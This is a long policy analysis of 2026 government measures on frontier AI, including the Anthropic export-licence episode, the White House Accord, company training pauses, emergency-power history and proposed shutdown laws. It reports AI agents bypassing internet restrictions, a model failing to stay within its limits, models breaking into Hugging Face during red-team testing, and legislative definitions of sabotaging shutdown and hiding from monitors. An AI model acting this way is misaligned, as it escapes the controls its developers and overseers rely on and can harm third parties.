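Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that talks had produced "significant progress", and he let organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reports. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

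S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal, but Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government measures, lists the control as revoked on 30 June. The difference may come from Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially restored only to a set of American organisations while it kept working with the government to widen access.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised early access and computing power for joint research, and said it would tell officials about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication.

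Spencer Fane calls the result a ceasefire. Lutnick kept the power to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he gave no criteria for doing so. The exact terms of those promises were still undisclosed in mid-July. Anthropic gained no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and customers such as Legion gained no protection.

Lutnick's remarks made the arrangement look more like licensing than the June order allows. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In September he said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). This supports Heath's worry that a company's standing with officials matters more than any criterion published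 in advance.

OpenAI accepted similar limits without a known licence order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary review. The letter to Anthropic had thus created a penalty for staying outside the review, which the executive order did not contain.

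The dispute also produced a proposal for the missing threshold. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
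- How easily can someone obtain the technique?

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what the June flaw made possible, the flaw would score low on the first question. The government could have disputed that score with its own evidence. However, the scale is not binding, and the companies drafting it would be scoring flaws in their own products.

### The review framework and the White House Accord

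The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), and the administration missed the deadline. Six days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a new process, but many of its details remained confidential.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A published test of hacking ability might show attackers which skills officials fear most, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the export limits. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish the procedure, so that developers would know who decides, how long the decision takes and how to contest it.

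On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

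The accord is broader than the June letter because it covers six companies and does not depend on one disputed flaw. An outside auditor could also find problems that a company would rather not report. But a signatory can leave, and other developers have no obligations under the accord. A president can also close an office such as the force if he created it by his own authority. The strongest pressure on the companies to comply may be the export power that Commerce used in June, whose legality no court has tested.

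### The companies' own pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise of restraint when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a lead is rare, since the model in first place on Epoch AI's index typically stays there for about seven weeks. The new condition therefore exempts the company from pausing in most of the situations where a pause would hurt it.

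Companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year, after incidents involving their own models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

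In late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

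These decisions are stronger evidence of restraint than a pledge, because the companies lost time and possibly revenue. But each pause followed a failure, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The August pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI has published figures on research its agents did in October, so its September pause either ended soon or did not cover every model in use. A developer that shelves a release can also still use the model internally.

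The companies were more willing to accept scrutiny than to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The evaluators were the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own, and Altman matched that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so voluntary restraint is most likely to last where companies give up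 little or where competitors accept the same limits.

### Durability and speed

None of the measures meets all four tests for a durable rule.

| Measure | General? | Published? | Legal basis | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June | No, it named two models | No, reporters obtained copies | Disputed, with no court ruling | Ended after 18 days |
| Terms of 30 June | No, they bind one company | In part | Anthropic's promises and the threat of a new licence requirement | Lutnick said in September that Anthropic had complied |
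| Review under the June order | In form, but officials choose the models | The order is public, its test is classified | The president's authority, with no duty on companies | Agencies missed the deadline |
| White House Accord | Only for six signatories | Yes | No legal force | Too recent to judge |
| Company pauses | No, each covered one company | Companies announced them | None | Weeks, where the end is known |

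The June letter did less to produce a general rule than the first chip letters did. BIS turned its August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD into a rule for all exporters within six weeks. Mayer Brown suggested a similar step for models, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worried it and publish a temporary control on any model that had them. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips, not the use of models. Kessler gave one reason for the reluctance to write a general rule in July, when he told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but pointed to the voluntary order as the framework for the time being.

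The government's claim of power outlasted the letter, as Higgs would have expected. A court could still reject the claim, but until one does, developers have to plan for the possibility of another letter at any time.

The episode also shows that governments can act quickly on frontier AI. Commerce intervened three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested it within 18 days. Much of this speed came from conditions that other cases may lack. Amazon had access to the White House, and Anthropic could cut off its users, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

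Officials were much slower to agree on what made a model too dangerous. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, in a joint effort that Anthropic says took thousands of hours. The person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the launch. If that is right, officials approved the model, banned it and approved it again in about three weeks. The new classifier may justify the final approval, but nobody outside the government can check the first two decisions against a standard, because officials had not published one. The 30-day review would have given officials more time with the model, but it would not have settled how serious a flaw had to be to justify a ban.

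## What became of earlier temporary measures

Most of the AI measures of 2026 are too new to show how long such measures last, but governments have long used temporary measures in other fields. That history includes examples that support both Heath, who expects hasty measures to fade, and Higgs, who expected emergency powers to accumulate.

### Export controls under declared emergencies

American export control is the clearest case of a temporary arrangement that lasted. Congress gave the Export Administration Act of 1979 an expiry date and then repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate or prohibit many foreign transactions during an emergency. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies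 Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, shows six of these declarations between October 1983 and August 2001. The first lasted 67 days, the second lasted about 15 months, and the last is still in force. Together they covered about 28 of the nearly 35 years from October 1983 to August 2018, when Congress passed a permanent replacement.

In the sixth declaration, *Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, Bush (2001) declared an emergency over "the unrestricted access of foreign parties to U.S. goods and technology", given that the 1979 act had expired. The emergency arose because Congress had not passed a bill, rather than because of an attack or shortage.

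A president can renew a national emergency without a vote in Congress. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* explains. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress had to switch to a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

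Presidents have renewed the 2001 emergency 25 times, often in nearly the same words. In his *Notice* (2002), Bush explained the renewal by saying that Congress had not renewed the 1979 act. President Trump gave the same reason in his notice of 13 August 2018, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018), although he signed the Export Control Reform Act the same day as part of the annual defence bill.

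The new act did not end the emergency, which Bush had declared because the old law had expired and which has now continued for eight years since the act arrived. Congress had left a few sections of the old law in place, on sanctions against foreign companies that break certain export controls or help spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons. Later notices, such as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024), cite those sections instead. In *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025), Trump told Congress that he was extending the emergency for another year, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records the next extension.

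Congress took 17 years to replace the old act partly because delay had little effect while the emergency was in place. The model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* predicts that renewal depends on what happens if a law lapses. When the old act lapsed, almost nothing changed for exporters, who faced the same regulations and the same agency. Legislators who wanted stricter controls and those who wanted looser ones therefore had little reason to compromise. Congress even strengthened the substitute, IEEPA, by raising its penalties in 2006 and 2007.

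The regulations did well throughout on the tests for a durable rule. They were general and published, had a legal basis, and survived two changes of president. But Congress had debated and passed the system years earlier, and the emergency only kept it running. The case is therefore good evidence that emergency powers can preserve an established rule for decades, but weaker evidence that a new restriction written in a few days would last as long.

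### How long declared emergencies last

Emergencies under IEEPA have been neither rare nor brief, although a House committee reported when Congress wrote the law that "emergencies are by their nature rare and brief". An update of *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) counts 77 emergencies declared under the law by September 2025, of which 46 were still in effect. The January 2024 version put their average length at nearly nine years. An older Brennan Center guide gives an average of 9.6 years for declared emergencies of all kinds over four decades. These averages understate how long emergencies eventually last if they count unfinished ones only up to the present.

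Presidents declared 34 emergencies between November 1979 and the end of 2001, and these varied widely in length. By a count of the Brennan Center's list, 14 ended within five years, four lasted between five and ten years, and 16 lasted longer than ten. Ten of those 16 were still in force in June 2026. Most of the 34 had therefore ended, though four of the 14 short ones ended only because new emergency orders replaced them on the same subject.

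Very few emergencies ended because a president let the renewal date pass. The list has four for which the Brennan Center found neither a renewal nor a formal end, including one on swine flu in 2009 and one on foreign equipment in the American power grid in 2020. Trump declared the power-grid emergency eight months before he left office, and by its first anniversary his successor had already suspended the order for 90 days. A missed date also does not always end an emergency in practice. By the Brennan Center's reckoning, an emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come too early, but presidents have kept renewing it.

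Congress has seldom intervened to end an emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress never voted to terminate one between 1976 and 2019, and that as of January 2024 none had ended without the president's assent. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 through a joint resolution that President Biden signed.

Several current emergencies relate to AI infrastructure. Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign technology in American communications networks, and the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continues it. Biden declared another in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chips and AI, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) records that Trump extended it in August 2026. Trump also declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in 2025 and relied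 on it for an order on the electricity grid's reliability.

An emergency declaration restricts people only through the orders a president issues under it, and it can outlast those orders. President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency over Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

### Studies of sunset clauses

Legislatures also pass laws with sunset clauses, which make them expire on a fixed date. Researchers could in principle count how many of these laws legislatures renew, but few have tried. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) write that sunset clauses "have rarely been the subject of serious study". There is no reliable renewal rate to compare with the figures for emergencies.

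Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* addresses a related question, whether sunset laws help American states' economies. It summarises an analysis that he and a co-author published in 2025. Laws that abolish an agency unless the legislature reauthorises it were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though these varied widely between states. Laws that cancel regulations also helped, but only where legislators actually reviewed each regulation and the regulation lapsed unless they acted to keep it. The study measured economic results and did not count renewals. States that review their agencies carefully may also be better run in other ways, so sunset laws may not account for all of the gains.

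Quandt recommends that temporary measures lapse by default, so that renewing them is an active choice. The emergencies do lapse by default, but one person can renew them with a short notice, and Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the process a formality. An expiry date does little if the official who wants the power also decides whether to extend it.

### The 2023 reporting order

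President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 contained the first federal reporting requirement for frontier models. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and power of each cluster. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 990 trillion operations a second each. This cluster threshold is more than 130 times the one in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

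Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government give priority to military orders and collect information from industry. Critics thought it a stretch to use a law about wartime supply to require safety reports on commercial software. The first reports were due in late January 2024. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's whole executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day, as the Republican platform had promised. The order had lasted 448 days, and the reporting requirement about a year.

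Officials began to want the information again soon after companies stopped having to report it. Seventeen months after the duty ended, Trump's own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The reporting duty had burdened companies little compared with a licence requirement. Its early end shows that a light burden does not protect a measure if a new president has campaigned against it.

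### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

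The authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which expressly lets national authorities impose a temporary limit or a ban on data processing. In April it published conditions that included clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, after 28 days.

This episode resembles the suspension of Anthropic's models. In both cases, a developer withdrew a service from a whole market within about a day and restored it within weeks on agreed terms. But the Italian authority published its reasons and conditions, and it acted under a general law that had already applied for five years. Its investigation continued after the service returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal. In January 2025 the authority used the same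 power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order that let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's board for up to a year. The government said it had found serious governance failures and feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. The order relied on the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which was meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency.

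China responded within days by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days. By then China had begun to let supplies resume. In October an Amsterdam court had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive under ordinary company law. That suspension did not depend on the minister, and it stayed in force.

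The government was willing to use the order, which had legal force, but the order did not account for who controlled the next step in the supply chain. A ministry that seizes one chokepoint may find that another government holds a second one. The episode led to no general rule, although future ministers can still use the 1952 act.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

IEEPA, the law that had kept export controls in force, came before the Supreme Court after Trump used it for tariffs. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs of up to 25 per cent on imports from Canada and Mexico, up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods and a baseline of 10 per cent on all trading partners, according to the American Society of International Law. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs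 (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

Companies won their challenge to the tariffs, but slowly. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariffs on Canada and Mexico took effect on 4 March 2025 and lasted 353 days. Even a company that is certain to win may therefore be subject to an unlawful emergency measure for about a year.

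The ruling also left the emergencies in effect. Trump ended the tariffs by executive order on the day of the decision, but 32 days later he renewed the emergency over trade deficits. He had also declared an emergency over Cuba in January 2026 and used it to threaten tariffs on countries that supplied the island with oil. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he dropped these tariffs but kept the emergency. He later used it to impose sanctions.

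The decision has a limited effect on AI infrastructure. IEEPA still lets a president prohibit exports in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so a future president could probably use it for chip controls if the 2018 act ever failed. But the government could hardly use IEEPA to charge for exports, for example by demanding a share of chip revenue like the 15 per cent that Nvidia and AMD agreed to in 2025. Lawyers disputing the claim that remote use of a model is an export could also cite the ruling as an example of judges declining to read a general word in a security law broadly. However, that claim depends on the 2018 act, which the Court did not interpret.

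Courts had earlier limited IEEPA in a way that bears more directly on access to AI models. In August 2020, Trump used the emergency over communications technology to order restrictions on the video app TikTok. According to the Congressional Research Service, two federal courts blocked them under IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials". The government argued that it was restricting only dealings between businesses. The judges answered that Congress had also forbidden indirect regulation, and that users could not exchange videos through an app that no longer worked. The same reasoning could stop a president from using IEEPA to cut off a chatbot by restricting only its developer's business dealings.

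### The cases compared

The table compares these measures with those from the chip, data-centre and Anthropic cases. A trigger is the event officials were reacting to. Where there was no single event, the table gives the delay from the decision to its effect.

| Measure | Legal basis | Days from trigger to effect | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls under the 2001 emergency | IEEPA | 0, as the statute expired | 17 years | Export Control Reform Act |
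| Chip letters to Nvidia and AMD, 2022 | Export Control Reform Act | 0 from receipt | About 42 days | Interim final rule for all exporters |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | About 450 from the October 2023 rule to the text | Never enforced | Remote-access rule |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act, partly contested | About 1,130 from the October 2023 rule | In force | Nothing yet |
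| US reporting order, 2023 | Defense Production Act | 90 from the order | About a year | Voluntary review, June 2026 |
| Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 | EU data-protection law | 11 from the data leak | 28 days | Conditions for OpenAI, then a fine |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 | Goods Availability Act | 0 from the order | 50 days | No general rule |
| US tariffs on Canada and Mexico, 2025 | IEEPA, wrongly | 31 from the order | 353 days | Order ending them |
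| Texas grid pause, 2026 | Governor's letter | 0 from the letter | At least 117 days | Standard contract proposed |
| Texas permit pause, 2026 | Governor's letter | 0 on paper; some approvals continued | 56 days | Ordinary permits |
| Irish limits on data centres, 2021 | Electricity Regulation Act | No datable trigger | 4 years | National connection policy |
| Dutch data-centre pause, 2022 | Spatial Planning Act | No datable trigger | 9 months | National planning rules |
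| Singapore's data-centre pause, 2019 | Control of state land | No datable trigger | 2 to 3 years | Competition for capacity |
| Letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Export-control law, disputed | 3 from the models' release | 18 days | Terms with one company |

Twelve of the 14 measures have ended or, in the case of the Diffusion Rule, never began. A general rule or standing policy followed six of those 12. This split can't be used to estimate how often temporary measures become law, because the cases were chosen for being about technology or well documented, and measures that lapse quietly leave less documentation. Fourteen cases are also too few to separate five overlapping explanations, but they can show which ones have obvious exceptions.

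### Why some measures lasted

Of the measures' features, scope best matches how long they lasted in the table. The four measures aimed at named companies lasted 18, 28, 42 and 50 days, while the general measures that took effect and have ended lasted between 56 days and 17 years. This is probably because a single company can bargain. Once it fixes the fault or accepts terms, officials have what they wanted, so a measure that ends quickly may have succeeded. Huawei, which has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, is an important exception. Its listing names one company but belongs to a published system with its own procedures and staff, and no settlement with Huawei has removed it.

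Having a statute behind a measure does little to explain whether it lasted, because officials could cite one for nearly every measure in the table, including the ones that collapsed. A poor fit between the statute and the measure matters if somebody sues, as the tariffs show, but the next president can drop even a measure that fits well. The new administration dropped the Diffusion Rule although BIS had firm authority over most of it. Even a statute written for the purpose may go unenforced. After the courts blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and then extended the delay several times.

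Knowing whether a measure continues or lapses by default also doesn't help much in predicting how long it will last. The export-control emergency would have lapsed every August without renewal, but it has lasted for 25 years. Biden's reporting order had no end date and lasted 15 months. In both cases, one person could decide the outcome with a signature, by renewing the emergency or ending the order. A single signature could not have extended the Dutch data-centre pause in the same way, because the pause was bound to end unless officials finished a planning rule.

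Having an agency run a temporary measure seems to help it last mostly when the agency can also write the replacement. BIS could turn its chip letters into a rule, and the Irish regulator could write its own connection policy. But Governor Abbott needed the Texas legislature for much of what he wanted, and Italy's authority could not rewrite European law. An agency also needs enough time before the next election. BIS followed its chip letters with a binding rule in six weeks. After the 2023 reporting order, it took more than ten months just to propose a rule, and a new president took office four months later. An interim final rule might have kept the reporting duty in place for a while.

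Some of the lasting measures had a constituency, meaning people with a stake in keeping them, which several of the short-lived ones lacked. Other electricity customers gain when a data centre has to support the grid. The reporting order gave officials information but gave companies and voters nothing they would miss. Opposition also matters. Carmakers wanted Nexperia's chips back, and importers challenged the tariffs in court. This explanation is the hardest to test, because it is tempting to find a constituency for any measure that survived.

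The largest developers are the most important constituency for rules on frontier models, and their position is ambiguous. According to Heath in Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico in June 2026 that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations, saying that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. But if Heath is right that informal discretion suits large developers, they have no strong reason to demand that officials turn letters and voluntary reviews into a general rule.

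### Powers that remained

Governments usually kept the legal power to make a rule, whether or not the rule itself lasted. The Defense Production Act remained in force after the AI reporting requirement ended, and on a single day in April 2026 Trump issued five determinations under another part of it, all connected with the energy emergency. Biden ended Trump's emergency at the Mexican border on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in 2025. The Dutch government issued the Nexperia order under a law that was 73 years old.

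This supports Higgs more than Heath, but in a limited way. A power restricts nobody during the years it goes unused, and officials who use it again must start from the beginning, without the thresholds, trained inspectors or accumulated decisions that a lasting rule provides. A surviving power therefore offers little assurance of steady AI oversight, and it leaves a risk of arbitrary action even after every order has lapsed.

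Among the American cases here, courts did the most to take powers away, in the tariff and TikTok rulings, and they acted only because somebody sued. Congress made a broader attempt in the 1970s, after its committees found that declared emergencies had run without a break for over four decades and that presidents still used a law from the First World War to control foreign trade and finance. Congress confined that law to wartime and passed a narrower one, IEEPA, for peacetime emergencies, with reports and yearly renewals as checks.

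## Laws that would give governments standing power to act quickly

Most of the hasty measures of 2026 relied on powers that legislatures had written for other purposes. A legislature can instead create a power for frontier AI before any crisis, specifying who may use it, on what evidence and for how long. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wants Congress to do this soon, partly because the powers officials now use give the affected company no due process. By early December 2026, the European Union had a standing power to restrict a model. Three American states had passed narrower laws, and the bills that would let a federal official stop a model were still in committee.

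### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. If a test raises well-founded concern about a Europe-wide risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

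The Commission has begun with requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and name the fines for false or misleading answers. Before demanding changes to a model, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer makes in them legally binding. Anthropic also made promises when it settled with the US Commerce Department in June, but no published law governed what the department could ask for.

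The Commission's powers are broad, general and published, but it has not yet shown that it can use them quickly. The act sets no timetable for moving from a first request to an order, and a developer could prolong each step by disputing the evidence.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must also publish transparency reports on their models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the digest in the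 California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This would give the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. It is the only one of the three laws to do so, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

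These laws limit officials partly by giving them little power. California's attorney general has to sue a developer and can win at most $1 million per violation. The state might learn of a dangerous model from a report within days, but it would need some other law to stop the model.

### Two federal bills for stopping a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers any company that operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, offers that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

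Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
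- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the homeland security secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, the secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The order stays in force during this process. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

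The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925). The secretary would first issue a provisional order, after making a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.

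A provisional order expires after at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of justifying the order. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Every order must state the conditions that would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

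The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its sponsors posted a text that has "10✖26", which would mean 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In committee | In committee, under revision |
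| Who acts | European Commission | State attorney general | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger for stopping a model | Breach of duties or a serious risk | No such power | An incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | Documents and tests | Proof in court | Secretary's determination | Preliminary determination, then written finding |
| Time limit on an order | None fixed | Not applicable | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
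| Court review | EU courts | Attorney general must sue | At once | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Updating | Commission can change thresholds | Yearly advice to the legislature | Yearly agency rule on who is covered | Agency can raise thresholds |

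Each federal bill lacks a safeguard that the other has. A company could challenge a Kill Switch order in court the next day, but the order might otherwise last indefinitely. A FRONTIER order would expire, but for up to 45 days a developer could bring only constitutional claims against it.

### Applying the Kill Switch Act to the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill probably would not have covered that breach. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the models were one of OpenAI's GPT models and another it had not yet released. OpenAI had prompted them to attempt advanced exploitation in an internal test of their hacking abilities.

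Whether the act covers OpenAI depends on the meaning of its revenue condition. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means all its large AI systems together, OpenAI easily qualifies. If it means one particular system, no model could bring its developer under the act until the calendar year after its release. A model released in 2026, for example, had no revenue in 2025.

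Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the breach might fall outside the bill because covered systems are those offered to third parties. That reading is reasonable, but the bill can also be read another way. It defines covered technology only by the cost of its computing power and applies the third-party test to the company. If OpenAI is covered because of the models it sells, its expensive unreleased models may be covered too.

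The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws, and the breach began in such a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment when they entered another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

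If the government won that argument, it would still need to show that one of the four incidents had occurred. There are no reports of deaths, $100 million in damage or a defied shutdown order. Loss of control fits best, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might reply that it had asked for exploitation and the models merely chose the wrong target, but it would struggle to argue that breaking into another company was an intended goal.

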